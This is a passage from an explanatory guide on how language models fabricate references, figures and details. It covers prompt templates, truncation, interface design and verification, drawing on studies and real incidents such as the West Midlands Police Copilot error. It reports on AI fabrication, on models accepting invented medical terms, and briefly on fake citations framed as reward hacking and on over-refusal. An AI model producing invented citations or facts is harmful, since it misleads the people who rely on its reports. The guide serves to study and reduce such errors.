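The longer sets contained more documents, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of length from that of having a larger number of similar records to confuse. A single 300-page contract might cause fewer problems than 300 pages of invoices, but this would need testing.

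### When the model never receives the whole document

Software can also cut a document before the model receives it. An upload tool may keep only the first part of a file, or a chat program may drop the oldest messages when a conversation gets too long. Doing this without warning is called silent truncation. Even a careful developer could cause it by mistaking the size of the context window for the maximum input. For example, a program that fills GPT-6 Astra's whole context window exceeds the maximum input by about 190 pages, so some part of the system has to refuse the request or cut it.

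Silent truncation leads to fabrication because it can make a question unanswerable without the user knowing. Suppose the analyst asks for the revenue figure on page 240, but the model received only the first 200 pages. Roig used this kind of question to provoke fabrication, and even at 32,000 tokens the median model failed about a quarter of the time. The earlier pages also contain many other revenue figures, so the model can easily produce a plausible wrong one.

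Several signs should make her suspicious:

- All the page references in a long summary come from the first part of the document.
- The model reports that a chapter is missing when it is in the file.
- Its account of the last chapter is so general that it would fit any company in the industry.
- It gets a figure wrong with the whole file but right when she supplies only the chapter that contains it.

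The last sign could also mean that the model received the whole file but processed it poorly because of its length. To find out which, she can put a different made-up code word at the beginning, middle and end of a copy of the file and ask the model to list all three. If only the last word is missing, the software probably cut the end. If only the middle word is missing, poor recall is more likely, since models are worse at retrieving information from the middle of a long text. The test is less useful in a product with retrieval, which may find the passages with the code words without ever giving the model the whole file. Developers can compare the API's input token count with the length of the document.

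An output limit can also cut an answer short. This is obvious when the text stops in the middle of a sentence, but a table that ends after a complete row can look finished. Anyone extracting figures from 40 documents should count the rows to check that none are missing.

### Choosing a temperature and splitting documents

Most people are better off leaving the temperature unchanged and focusing on the model and the documents. However, a temperature at or near 0 makes results easier to repeat and compare when extracting data from short files. Roig suggests 0.4 or 0.7 if an open-weight model gets stuck in loops on long files. Temperatures above 1 have no obvious use in factual work. Running a request several times at the default temperature is more informative than running it at 0 when the answer matters and is hard to look up. Disagreement between the answers is a warning, although agreement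 does not prove that they are right.

Splitting a long document is worthwhile when the answer is in one identifiable place. The analyst can use the table of contents to find the chapter on European sales and supply only that, together with any page that defines its terms or units. To compare two companies, she can extract the figures from each report separately, check them, and then ask for the comparison in a new request containing only those figures. Models do badly when they have to combine facts from a very long set of documents. Qwen3 Coder 480B's accuracy on such questions fell from 93 per cent at 32,000 tokens to 61 per cent at 200,000.

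Splitting a document carelessly can make fabrication more likely. Suppose a user splits 300 pages into seven parts and asks the model for the same figure from each part. Only one part contains it, so six of the questions are unanswerable. If the model invents an answer to 5 per cent of such questions and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one invented figure is 26 per cent. The user can reduce the risk by choosing the right part themselves, or by asking for the page number and exact sentence with every figure and discarding any they cannot find in the document.

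## Standing instructions and the wording of requests

The analyst could ask for a page number and an exact sentence every time she wants a figure, or she could put that request in a template once. Everyone who uses the template would then get both by default, including colleagues who have never read its text. Bad instructions spread the same way. The head of research's quota of three sources per page applies to every report in the project, even one on an obscure market for which the model can find only 12 relevant sources.

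A standing instruction makes some continuations more probable, but it adds no facts beyond those it contains. If a template requires papers from 2026, the model can easily write "2026" in the year field, but the template doesn't supply a real paper from that year.

### Date limits

Zhao and colleagues measured what such demands do to references. They put 144 questions from six fields, ranging from medicine to the humanities, to four models without retrieval and at temperature 0. Each answer was a paragraph with a reference list. The team asked every question with five different prompts:

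- The baseline prompt asked for exactly five references.
- The date-limit prompt asked for five references from a stated span of years, which always ended in 2025 and was typically five years long.
- The survey prompt asked for eight references, arranged under three or four approaches to the subject.
- The non-disclosure prompt asked for five references and told the model not to claim access to memorised training documents, a policy that some commercial writing assistants have.
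- The combined prompt asked for eight references and imposed all three constraints.

The models produced 17,443 references. The table gives the share that the researchers' software could match to a real work:

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 38.1% | 23.5% | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Date limit | 11.9% | 1.9% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Survey | 47.5% | 20.3% | 2.0% | 3.8% |
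| Non-disclosure | 34.9% | 17.5% | 7.8% | 4.5% |
| Combined | 10.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The date limit worsened the references more than any other single constraint. Only about 14 of GPT-4o's 720 date-limited references matched a real work. The share that the software labelled as fabricated rose from 28.1 to 45.1 per cent for GPT-4o and from 15.7 to 34.7 per cent for Claude Sonnet. The software classed the rest as unresolved.

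The models nevertheless followed the instructions. At most 2.6 per cent of any model's references fell outside the permitted years, and the entries had the required fields. A manager who checked only that a list contained five complete, recent references would have approved nearly all of them.

Zhao and colleagues chose recent years because models have the least training data on recent papers, which have had little time to appear in other papers' bibliographies. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, probably had little data on some of the permitted years. But most of a typical five-year span was early enough for the model to have cited real papers, and it often failed to.

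The non-disclosure policy had a smaller effect. The fall for GPT-4o was barely distinguishable from chance, and the fall for Claude Sonnet was not distinguishable from it. However, models left out identifiers more often, and the share of Llama's references with an identifier fell by 11.4 percentage points. A firm that adds such a policy to its template may therefore make references harder to check.

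These models are old, and the researchers tried only one wording of each prompt. The percentages are therefore poor estimates for current tools, though newer models also seem to do worse on recent work. Naser asked ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, for references on about 100 topics. The hallucination rate was 55.0 per cent when the request was for the most important and influential papers, and 74.1 per cent when it was for the most significant advances from 2020 to 2025. All ten models did worse on recent work, by 12 to 24 percentage points.

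The gap between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone. Naser estimates that 58.3 per cent of the citations he counted as hallucinated were probably real papers that narrowly missed his match threshold, so outright fabrication was much rarer than either rate. Both rates are higher than the 41.7 per cent for his whole audit, probably because the audit included an easier task in which models chose papers from a supplied list. He tested small and mid-sized models, so the gap may differ for the largest ones.

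Market reports often need recent sources, and a date limit is reasonable if the tool can search for them. Without search, the tool may be unable to meet the limit. For example, on 27 November 2026, almost seven of "the last 12 months" fall after GPT-6 Astra's knowledge cutoff.

### Fixed numbers of references

The experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows that models will fill a quota with references that nobody can verify. With the combined prompt, Llama returned an average of 7.99 of the eight references requested, but fewer than one in a hundred matched a real work. All five prompts specified an exact number of references, so the results cannot show how much a quota adds to fabrication.

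A longer list can have a better verification rate and still create more work. The survey prompt raised Claude Sonnet's rate from 38.1 to 47.5 per cent, perhaps because a broad overview let it choose papers it could recall accurately. But the average number of references without a match rose from about three in a list of five to about four in a list of eight.

Naser's standing instructions told the model to cite only papers it was confident existed, but also to list at least eight. These rules conflict when the model is confident of fewer than eight. The high hallucination rates show that the confidence rule did not prevent fabrication when combined with a quota, but Naser did not test the rule without the quota.

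Asking for "up to eight, and fewer if you find fewer" removes the conflict. It also produces a shorter list, which may leave out real papers that the model could have named with less confidence. Those omissions matter more early in a literature search, when someone will look up every suggestion, than in a finished report.

Another option is to ask for no references at all. In one part of his audit, Naser told models to explain a topic without citing anything, and his software found no formal citations in 3,030 responses. This shows that models reliably follow an instruction not to cite. It cannot establish Naser's broader conclusion, that requests to cite cause the fabrication and that models have no spontaneous tendency towards it, because he had forbidden citations.

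An analyst could tell the model not to include citations, use it to draft the argument, and then look for sources herself. Her draft would contain no fabricated references, but it could still contain invented facts, and she might find no support for a paragraph she had already written. Giving the model a list of checked sources and telling it to cite only from that list avoids some of these problems, though someone has to compile the list.

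### Permission to abstain and warnings about false details

A template can tell the model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information. Kabakuş (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Temperature and Instruction Strategies on Hallucination*, tested this on three small open models, Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B Instruct and Phi-3 Mini. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Changing the instructions affected accuracy more than changing the temperature did.

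Prompts with worked examples produced answers whose wording overlapped most with the reference answers, but the average overlap score was only 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling the models they could say "I don't know" brought their answers closer in meaning to the reference answers but lowered their precision. Kabakuş suggests that the models had become too ready to refuse.

The drop in precision is weak evidence against letting a model abstain. "I don't know" shares few words with a reference answer, so a model can lose points by abstaining even when it would otherwise have invented an answer. The standard tests that Kalai and colleagues criticised have a similar fault. An employer needs to know how many of the extra refusals replaced wrong answers and how many replaced right ones, which a word-matching score cannot show.

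Telling a model that it may decline to answer may also be too general an instruction when the request itself contains the false information. For *Multi model assurance analysis* (2025), Klang and colleagues wrote 300 simulated medical cases, each with one invented detail. According to HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info*, the invented details included a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". One answer described Helkand Disease, also invented, as a rare genetic disorder that causes diarrhoea and poor absorption of food.

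By default, the six models accepted or elaborated on the invented detail in 66 per cent of cases on average. A one-line caution in the prompt reduced this to 44 per cent, while setting the temperature to 0 did not significantly improve the result. If a request refers to an invented test as if it were real, the most probable answer may do the same. The model still chooses that answer at a temperature of 0, but a caution can make a different answer more probable.

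The test was adversarial, but the same thing can happen by accident. A doctor may mistype the name of a test, or an analyst may paste in a competitor's name that an AI tool made up in an earlier draft. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* quotes the lead author, Mahmud Omar, as saying that intentional and accidental errors can both mislead chatbots.

A newer model did worse by default but responded much better to a caution. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) found in a follow-up preprint, *New Model, Old Risks?*, that GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the false detail in 65 per cent of runs, compared with 53 per cent for GPT-4o. One cautionary prompt reduced GPT-5's rate to 7.67 per cent. A firm that upgrades its model without adding a caution could therefore see more of these errors.

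A cautious model might also flag details that are real but rare. Measuring only how often it accepts false details would miss this problem, because a model that rejected every unfamiliar test would score perfectly. A hospital trying out a cautionary instruction should therefore include some real but rare tests among the invented ones. Wording such as "If you cannot confirm that a term exists, say so and continue with the rest" limits the harm of wrongly flagging a real term, because the user still gets an answer.

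Kalai's rule of answering only above a stated level of confidence is harder to use in a template than an instruction such as "Write 'not found' if the document does not give the figure." The rule relies on the model's estimate of its own confidence, which may be poor. The "not found" instruction doesn't need that estimate, and a reader can check the model's answer against the document.

### Instructions for summaries

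When the model has the source text, prompts can affect what it leaves out as well as what it invents. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports 18 experiments in which GPT-4 turned transcripts of mock doctor's appointments into clinical notes, with 25 notes per experiment. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. A hallucination was a statement without support in the transcript, and an omission was a relevant detail missing from the note. Either was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

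Three of the experiments show how much the results could change:

| Errors in 25 notes | Structured prompt | Revised prompt | Facts extracted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major hallucinations | 4 | 1 | 25 |
| Major omissions | 24 | 10 | 47 |
| Minor omissions | 114 | 74 | 188 |

The structured and revised prompts both told the model to add nothing that was not in the transcript and to write "[NOT MENTIONED]" where information was missing. The model still produced four major hallucinations with the structured prompt, which also warned that every decision was "life or death". The revised prompt dropped that warning and gave more specific directions to leave out empty sections, mark a medical problem's status as "unknown" if the transcript didn't give it, preserve quantities, and record important negative findings, such as the absence of fever.

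These changes were made at the same time, so the experiment cannot show which of them helped. The fall in major hallucinations from four to one could easily be chance. The fall in omissions is more convincing and fits the new instructions, several of which named things to include.

The third column shows a change in workflow that made the notes much worse. The model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript, then wrote the note from the list. An error in the list could pass into the note, and the second step could not recover anything the first had left out. The analyst who extracts figures from two annual reports before comparing them runs the same risk unless she checks the figures between the two steps.

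In another series, the model had to write notes in fixed fields for an electronic record system. Revising the prompt over four versions cut major omissions from 61 to none, but reduced the total number of hallucinations only from four to three.

All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, and the baseline prompts came from the company's product. They tested only GPT-4, and 25 notes are too few to measure rare errors. Their rate of 1.47 hallucinated sentences per 100 across all the experiments cannot be used to predict the rate on other tasks, because in this task the model was given the whole conversation.

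The structured and revised prompts both demanded "ultra-concise" notes, but the revised one also demanded high detail and named what the model had to keep. The revised prompt led to fewer omissions, so omissions can be reduced without dropping the demand for brevity. Because both prompts demanded brevity, the comparison cannot show how brevity itself affects fabrication.

Brevity could be riskier when the request contains a false assumption. If a doctor asks for a one-line interpretation of a serum neurostatin result, the model has little space to explain that it cannot confirm the test exists. A one-number answer to "How large is the market?" leaves no room to add that the only available estimate is four years old. The analyst's forgotten instruction from March, "Be concise and sound confident", also discourages the model from expressing doubts that might prompt her to check. She can ask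 for short sentences and still require the model to state dates, units and uncertainty.

### A template rewritten

The template below combines the analyst's instruction and her head of research's quota with several other common demands. Both versions are invented examples.

> Write a ten-page market report. Be concise and sound confident. Cite at least three sources per page, all from the last 12 months, with author, title, date and link. Complete every row of the market table. Do not add comments or disclaimers.

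A model without search can satisfy the form of every instruction in this template only by inventing material. Even with search, it may not find 30 suitable sources, and the last sentence forbids it to tell anyone. A better version is:

> Search the web and read the attached reports before writing. Cite only sources you have opened in this conversation, up to three per page. Prefer sources from the last 12 months. If none supports a claim, use an older source and state its date. Copy each source's author, title, date and link from the source itself. For every figure, give the page or section and the exact sentence that supports it. Write "not found" for any citation detail or table cell you cannot fill from a source. If you cannot confirm that a company, product or term in the request exists, say so and continue with the rest. Use short sentences, but keep units, dates and doubts. End with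 a list of claims that still need a source.

| Change | Reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Search and read before writing | Recent sources may be missing from the model's training | Slower answers, and no report if search is unavailable |
| Cite only opened sources | Discourages references from memory | Loses real works behind paywalls or in unreadable files |
| "Up to three" replaces "at least three" | Removes the quota that the model might fill with inventions | Perhaps 12 citations where the old template demanded 30 |
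| Preference for recent work replaces a strict limit | Allows an older real source when no recent one exists | Some older evidence, which a client may reject |
| "Not found" for missing details | Gives the model a truthful way to complete the format | Incomplete references that someone has to finish |
| Exact sentence for every figure | Makes an invented or misread figure easier to catch | A longer draft, with quotations to remove later |
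| Empty table cells allowed | The requested figure may not exist | A table that looks unfinished |
| Question unfamiliar names | The request itself may contain an error | Occasional doubts about genuine but obscure companies |
| Keep doubts, and list unsupported claims | Tells the reviewer where to look | A less confident draft and more work before publication |

The new template mainly inconveniences the analyst finishing the report, who may feel that it has made the tool worse because the old one produced a full table and 30 references in a single draft. If 18 of those references were invented or irrelevant, however, leaving them out loses nothing of value. The new template also leaves out real sources that the model could have named but couldn't open. The analyst can recover some of these by asking separately for leads, which she should keep out of the report until she has found and read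 them.

The corrected template cannot guarantee that a model will follow it. The model may still cite a page it has not opened or supply a supporting sentence that is not on the page, so someone still has to open the sources. The analyst must also delete her personal instruction to sound confident, because changing the project's template does not remove it and the two would conflict.

Before the head of research makes the new version the default for everyone, the team should try both templates on the same requests. Asgari and colleagues found that one of their later template-based methods produced more major hallucinations than the revised prompt it was meant to improve on. The trial should include at least one request with no true answer, such as the sales of an invented heat-pump manufacturer. It should also include several ordinary requests that a good analyst could answer, because a template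 that makes the model refuse everything is no improvement.

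## How the screen affects whether people check

The analyst uses her new template to ask for the exact sentence behind every figure, which helps only if she reads the sentence and opens the source. Hidden switches between models or reasoning levels can change the text she receives, while the screen's layout can affect whether she checks it. If two people receive the same invented reference, one may catch it because her screen made the source easier to open.

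### Source links and trust

People rarely open the sources cited in an AI answer during everyday searches. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Of their 68,879 unique Google searches, 12,593 produced an AI summary, and people clicked a source in the summary on 1 per cent of visits to those pages. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8 per cent of those visits, compared with 15 per cent of visits to pages without a summary. The summaries may not have caused that difference, because Google showed them more often for questions, which may need only a short answer.

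Pew's 1 per cent may be slightly too low, since the researchers recorded at most three source links per summary and would have missed clicks on others. *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* (PPC Land, 2025) reports that Google dismissed the study for its "flawed methodology and skewed queryset". A different set of searches could change the figure, but it would have to be many times higher for most people to be checking. A bigger limitation for professional use is that Pew's participants were mostly not searching for something they would have to sign.

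In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 paid participants ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate the answers. Participants checked a link in 193 (9.8 per cent) of the 1,976 answers that had links, and 58 per cent of the people who saw links never checked one. These figures use a generous definition of checking, which included moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address.

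People describe their own habits very differently. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38 per cent of participants said they always verify a model's output, 51 per cent said they do so selectively, and 11 per cent said they never do. The samples and tasks differ, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone exaggerated, but it is a good reason not to rely on a staff survey to measure how much people check.

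Few people open links, but Ding and colleagues found that participants gave higher trust ratings to answers with links, and that one link raised trust as much as five. Some participants saw random links taken from other people's questions. They trusted those answers less than answers with relevant links, but still more than answers with none.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger, preregistered experiment with 4,927 Americans, using text from Google's AI summaries. Adding references raised trust and willingness to share the answer, and valid references had no more effect than broken or invented ones. The two studies disagree about whether bad links earn less trust than good ones, perhaps because a link taken from a stranger's question can look obviously out of place. Both relied on self-reported trust, but they agree that a false reference can make the claim it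 is attached to more believable when the reader doesn't open it.

### Where the links go and how much they show

He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, compared ways of displaying sources. They asked 394 Americans to research a controversial topic with a chatbot that searched the web, then write a short essay using credible information. One group saw no sources. The others saw each source's title, website and a short extract in one of four layouts:

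| Layout | When source details appear | Mouse hovers per person | Clicks per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | When the user opens the list | 3.8 | 0.85, the highest |
| Card over the citation | When the mouse is on the citation | 5.2 | 0.32, the lowest |
| List at the end of the answer | Always | 26.7 | Between 0.32 and 0.85 |
| Sidebar level with the citation | Always | 24.0 | Between 0.32 and 0.85 |

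Most participants never clicked a source. They hovered far more in the layouts that always showed the details, but the cards in those layouts also took up more of the screen, so the mouse would sometimes have crossed them by accident. The pop-up cards may have had the fewest clicks because people felt they had learned enough from the extract. An extract can show that a page is about the wrong subject, but it often leaves out the definition or date needed to check a market figure.

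The sidebar was also the only layout that increased participants' agreement with the claims about their topic. Putting sources beside claims may therefore make an answer more persuasive. He and Liu planted no false sources, so their experiment cannot show which layout helps people catch one.

Links beside each claim are still more practical for the analyst, because she doesn't have to match a paragraph to a list of sources at the end. The most useful extract for her would be the supporting sentence itself, copied from the page by software, since an extract written by the model can also be fabricated.

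### Drafts already in the reply box

Someone given a finished draft edits instead of writing, and may never work out what the answer should have been. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, who gave 20 primary-care doctors 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained a serious error: a misspelt medicine, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic emergency mistaken for a stomach bug.

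At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and seven to nine sent each faulty draft unedited. Only one doctor corrected all four errors. Yet 90 per cent said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75 per cent thought the drafts were safe to use. The researchers suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, the remaining errors in a more reliable tool could be harder to catch.

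Because the simulation included so few doctors, the 65 per cent miss rate has a wide 95 per cent interval, from about 43 to 82 per cent. The planted errors were mistakes and omissions, not fabrications. Every doctor worked from drafts, so the simulation cannot show how many of the errors they would have avoided by writing from scratch.

Clinicians are more selective about AI drafts when the patients are real. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies. In three trials in working medical record systems, clinicians used 12, 17.5 and 20 per cent of the drafts. In the second trial, they sent only 2.6 per cent of drafts with little or no editing.

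Clinicians rejected most drafts, but that doesn't show they found the errors in the ones they kept. If both percentages in the second trial refer to all drafts, about 15 per cent of the drafts they used went out almost unchanged.

The typical system that Hu and colleagues describe lets the clinician start from the draft or from an empty reply. An employer could make the empty reply the default and put the draft behind a button, so that the clinician can think about the answer before seeing the draft. Neither the simulation nor the three trials compared these two screens, so the benefit is plausible but unproven.

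Carefully reviewing a draft can take up the time it was supposed to save. In a randomised trial that Hu and colleagues include, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, saved no time replying and sent longer replies. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, which found that drafts often missed the clinical context and could add editing work. If a manager introduces drafts and also cuts the time allowed for each message, people lose the time they need to check the drafts.

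Checking can be effective when people do it. *For the record*, a review of automated clinical notes, cites a study in which human editing cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. Fabricated details may be harder to spot than misheard words, though, because they usually fit the sentence, while a misheard word often makes no sense in it. *For the record* also warns that omissions are particularly hard to see.

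### Assistants inside other software

An assistant built into a word processor or search page can supply text that soon looks like the surrounding text. Once someone pastes an answer into a report, the next reader may not see the chat window, the prompt or any warning.

In 2025, a West Midlands Police report helped justify a ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters at a football match against Aston Villa on 6 November. The report listed an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. PC Gamer's *UK police apologise to parliament* (2026) reports that Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, told MPs in December that the error came from "social media scraping". On 6 January he told them, "We do not use AI," and blamed a Google search. He later wrote to the chair of the MPs' committee that the false match had come from Microsoft Copilot. He said that he and an assistant chief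 constable had until then understood that staff had found it only through Google.

In August 2026 the IOPC, the police watchdog for England and Wales, announced that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a staff member over the ban. Guildford had left the post by then. The IOPC will examine the false match, among other matters, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Former West Midlands Police chief investigated for ‘gross misconduct’* (2026). The investigation does not mean that the IOPC has found misconduct.

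Two senior officers believed that the false match had come from an ordinary search, and one of them told MPs so after he had admitted that the match was an error. Guildford's letter does not show whether the person who used Copilot knew that the answer came from AI, or whether the screen layout played any part. Whoever compiled the report could have checked the claim by looking for a date, a score or a match report, regardless of which software supplied it.

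A fact found through a Google search may still have come from AI. In Pew's data, 18 per cent of searches produced an AI summary. Li and Aral ran 11,372 queries from collections of real searches and got AI results for 42 per cent of those they ran with the location set to the United States. The rates probably differ because the two studies covered different mixes of queries. A reviewer who is told that a fact came from a search should ask to see the web page it came from.

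A team can keep AI text in a different colour until someone has checked it, so that colleagues are less likely to mistake it for checked text. This takes almost no effort, but it fails if a colleague removes the colour while tidying the formatting before the check.

### Displayed confidence

Some tools colour the words or statements that the model is less sure of, which ought to direct the reader to the weak points. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this on 192 Americans with degrees but no medical jobs. Each participant judged eight AI answers to hard medical questions, four of them wrong, and could open the links provided or search the web. Everyone saw the same answers, but with different information about the model's uncertainty:

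| Display | Agreed with the AI | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| One score for the whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| A score for each step of the argument | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Colour on individual words | 73.0% | 64.8% |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Colouring individual words made people agree with the AI more often, both when it was right (89 per cent, against 83 with no display) and when it was wrong (57 per cent, against 52). The colours were based on the probability the model gave each word, which helps explain why they were a poor guide. An invented year can be the most probable next word, and would then look safe.

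Showing scores for each step reduced checking. Participants who saw the scores clicked links on 32 per cent of questions, compared with 56 per cent for those who saw none, and they also searched the web less. One participant said the tool had already summarised all the key information. The size of the drop is uncertain because the paper also gives click rates for participants who saw scores of 12 per cent on right answers and 20 per cent on wrong ones, which cannot average 32. Even so, people can apparently treat a detailed display of doubt as a substitute for looking things up.

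Li and Aral found that highlighting the model's confidence lowered trust, even when the highlighting marked high confidence. This may be compatible with the increase in agreement, because Li and Aral asked people to rate their trust, while Villavicencio and colleagues also recorded what people decided. In the medical experiment, people's ratings of their confidence in the AI hardly differed between displays. An employer testing such a feature should therefore count the errors people catch rather than ask whether the colours make them more careful, because their answers could be wrong.

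Confidence colours can suggest where the analyst should start checking. They give her no good reason to skip the uncoloured figures.

### Warnings and acknowledgement boxes

Copilot's screen carries a notice that it can make mistakes, according to TGRT Haber's *Yapay zeka "halüsinasyon" gördü, fatura taraftara kesildi*, which cites an article in The Verge. Microsoft responded to the police case by saying that users should review the sources Copilot provides. That is sensible advice, but the same notice appears under true and invented answers, so readers can't use it to decide which answers to check.

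The American law firm Morgan & Morgan went further and required its lawyers to click. In early 2025, one of them, Rudwin Ayala, filed a motion against Walmart that cited invented cases. In *Declaration of T. Michael Morgan in Response to Order to Show Cause* (Morgan, 2025), his supervisor told the court that Ayala had mistakenly thought the firm's AI tool could research and draft a brief by itself. The firm had trained its lawyers, including Ayala, when it introduced the tool in November 2024.

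On 7 February the firm emailed its more than 1,000 lawyers to warn that they could lose their jobs for using made-up information in a court filing, according to the Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2025). Three days later the firm added a box to its AI platform that required lawyers, at the start of every session, to acknowledge the limitations of AI and their duty to verify.

Nobody has shown that the box made the firm's lawyers check more cases. Morgan signed his declaration only three days after the box appeared, and neither the declaration nor the later court decision includes a measurement of its effect. The firm's prompt action evidently did help it in court. Bloomberg Government's *Morgan & Morgan Lawyers Fined for ‘Hallucinated’ AI Citations* reports that the judge fined Ayala $3,000 and two colleagues, including Morgan, $1,000 each, but did not sanction the firm because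 it had already taken steps to make lawyers verify AI output.

An obvious objection to such boxes is that a lawyer who opens the tool ten times a day will soon click without reading. OpenAI's health feature offers some support for this, since most of its users had chosen not to let it ask permission every time. Villavicencio and colleagues also point out that people still accept wrong answers despite warnings on all the major platforms. But wording can matter, at least at first. They cite earlier work in which disclaimers reduced excessive trust, and an experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when the wording was "I'm not sure, but..." than when it was more impersonal.

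These experiments were too short to show how quickly office workers stop noticing a warning, which would take studies lasting months. Even if people read Morgan & Morgan's box, it appears too early, before there is a citation to verify and perhaps hours before the lawyer files anything. A message such as "This link did not open" or "No case with this name was found" would appear less often and identify something to fix. But people might then treat every citation without a message as safe, including real cases that do not support the argument.

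### Steps that someone has to complete

A tool can also make people do some work before they use its output. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tried six versions of this on 24 people doing short writing tasks. One version required a prompt of at least 20 words, and another made users write their own tentative answer before seeing the model's. A third blurred the answer unless the user held down four keys at opposite ends of the keyboard.

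All six versions increased the workload and the time taken, and made people feel that the text was more their own. The effects on memory were mixed. Chen and Gero did not measure whether people caught more errors, so the experiment is better evidence that such steps add work than that they prevent fabrication.

In Chen and Gero's study, extra effort helped when it went into composing or interpreting the answer, and got in the way when it went into meeting the software's requirements. During development, they found that people could easily get around a minimum prompt length, so they added a check for repeated text. An export form with the question "Have you verified all sources?" is even easier to get around, since it takes one click whether or not anyone has opened a source.

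A tool can also show the evidence before the answer. *VArify* (2026) describes a tool for food scientists that displays a graph and summary of the retrieved evidence and hides the model's response until the user presses a button. In a small test, one participant studied the graph first, as intended. Another found the order confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the button. A model also writes the summary, so anyone who checks the answer against it could miss what the summary omits or distorts.

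It would help if the analyst had to paste the supporting sentence and its page number from the source into a field beside each citation before exporting her report. Software could then search the source for that sentence. She could still paste a sentence that doesn't support her claim, but she would have had to open the document. At three minutes each, 12 citations would take her 36 minutes. The 30 that the old template required would take an hour and a half, and she would be much more likely to look for a way to avoid the check.

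## Checking output and measuring the fabrication rate

Checking goes faster if the analyst first confirms that a cited source exists, then that it covers the right subject, and only then looks for a supporting passage or compares quotations word for word. Software can do much of the early work, such as finding papers and testing links. It is much less reliable at judging whether a source supports a claim, so she should expect to spend most of her own time reading.

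### The order of checks

For a reference, she can ask four questions and stop as soon as an answer rules the reference out:

1. Does the work exist? She searches for the exact title in a scholarly database, and tries another if she finds nothing.
2. Do the authors, year and identifier match? She compares the whole entry with the publisher's record and opens the identifier to see where it leads.
3. Does the source support the claim? She finds the passage and reads enough around it to see which place, period and group of people it covers.
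4. Is the quotation exact? She searches the source for the quoted words and looks at what the quotation leaves out.

*Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), a paper on assessing computing dissertations, checks a citation's identifier first. Seeing whether a link opens is quick, but the result can mislead. *MuninAI* (2026) cites an evaluation of bibliographic entries for 931 papers in which the DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give a paper, was consistently the least accurate field. A dead DOI may therefore belong to a real paper, and a working one may lead to an unrelated paper, but searching for the title settles both cases.

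She should read the whole author list, because the incorrect lists in the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues typically began with a real first author.

A team also has to decide how to count citations with wrong details. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested twelve open models on 900 questions and counted a real work with the wrong year or journal as real. A real title with another paper's authors counted as fabricated, because no such work exists. Other researchers put both in the same category as wholly invented works. Any of these rules can work, but a team that switches rules partway through will change its measured fabrication rate.

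Similar questions apply to other material:

| Item | Does it exist? | Do the details match? | Does the source support the claim? | Is it exact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | Find the number, or the numbers behind it | Unit, currency, year and country | The source measures what the sentence describes | Check the digits and redo any calculation |
| Legal case | Find the decision in a court or legal database | Parties, court, date and case number | Read the ruling, and check that no later court has overruled it | Check that the quoted words are the court's, not a dissent or a party's argument |
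| Statement about a supplied document | Find the page | Right version, section and speaker | The passage goes as far as the statement does | Compare any quoted words with the file |

A figure can be correct even if it appears in no source. If sales rose from 2.4 million to 3.0 million units, the model may correctly write "25 per cent" although neither annual report contains that number. To check it, the analyst needs to find both sales figures and calculate the percentage increase. If she can find only one of them, the percentage is unsupported.

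The main scholarly indexes don't cover American case law, so a case's absence from them doesn't show that it was fabricated. Naboulsi used CourtListener, a free database of court decisions, and recorded cases with no match there as unverifiable rather than fabricated. That is a fair rule for research, because the database is incomplete, especially for unreported state decisions. A lawyer preparing a filing needs a stricter rule, which is to leave out any case unless they have found the decision itself.

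Negative statements, such as "the annual report mentions no product recalls", are the hardest to check because there is no passage to find. The analyst can search the file for "recall", "withdrawal" and "defect", then read the section on risks, but she can never confirm the statement as firmly as she could a page number.

### How automatic matching works

Checking 40 references by hand takes hours, so researchers and vendors have written software to do the early steps. The method that Zhao and colleagues used is typical. Their program gives a score to every candidate record that it finds in the scholarly databases Crossref and Semantic Scholar:

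score = 0.60 × title + 0.20 × authors + 0.15 × year + 0.05 × venue

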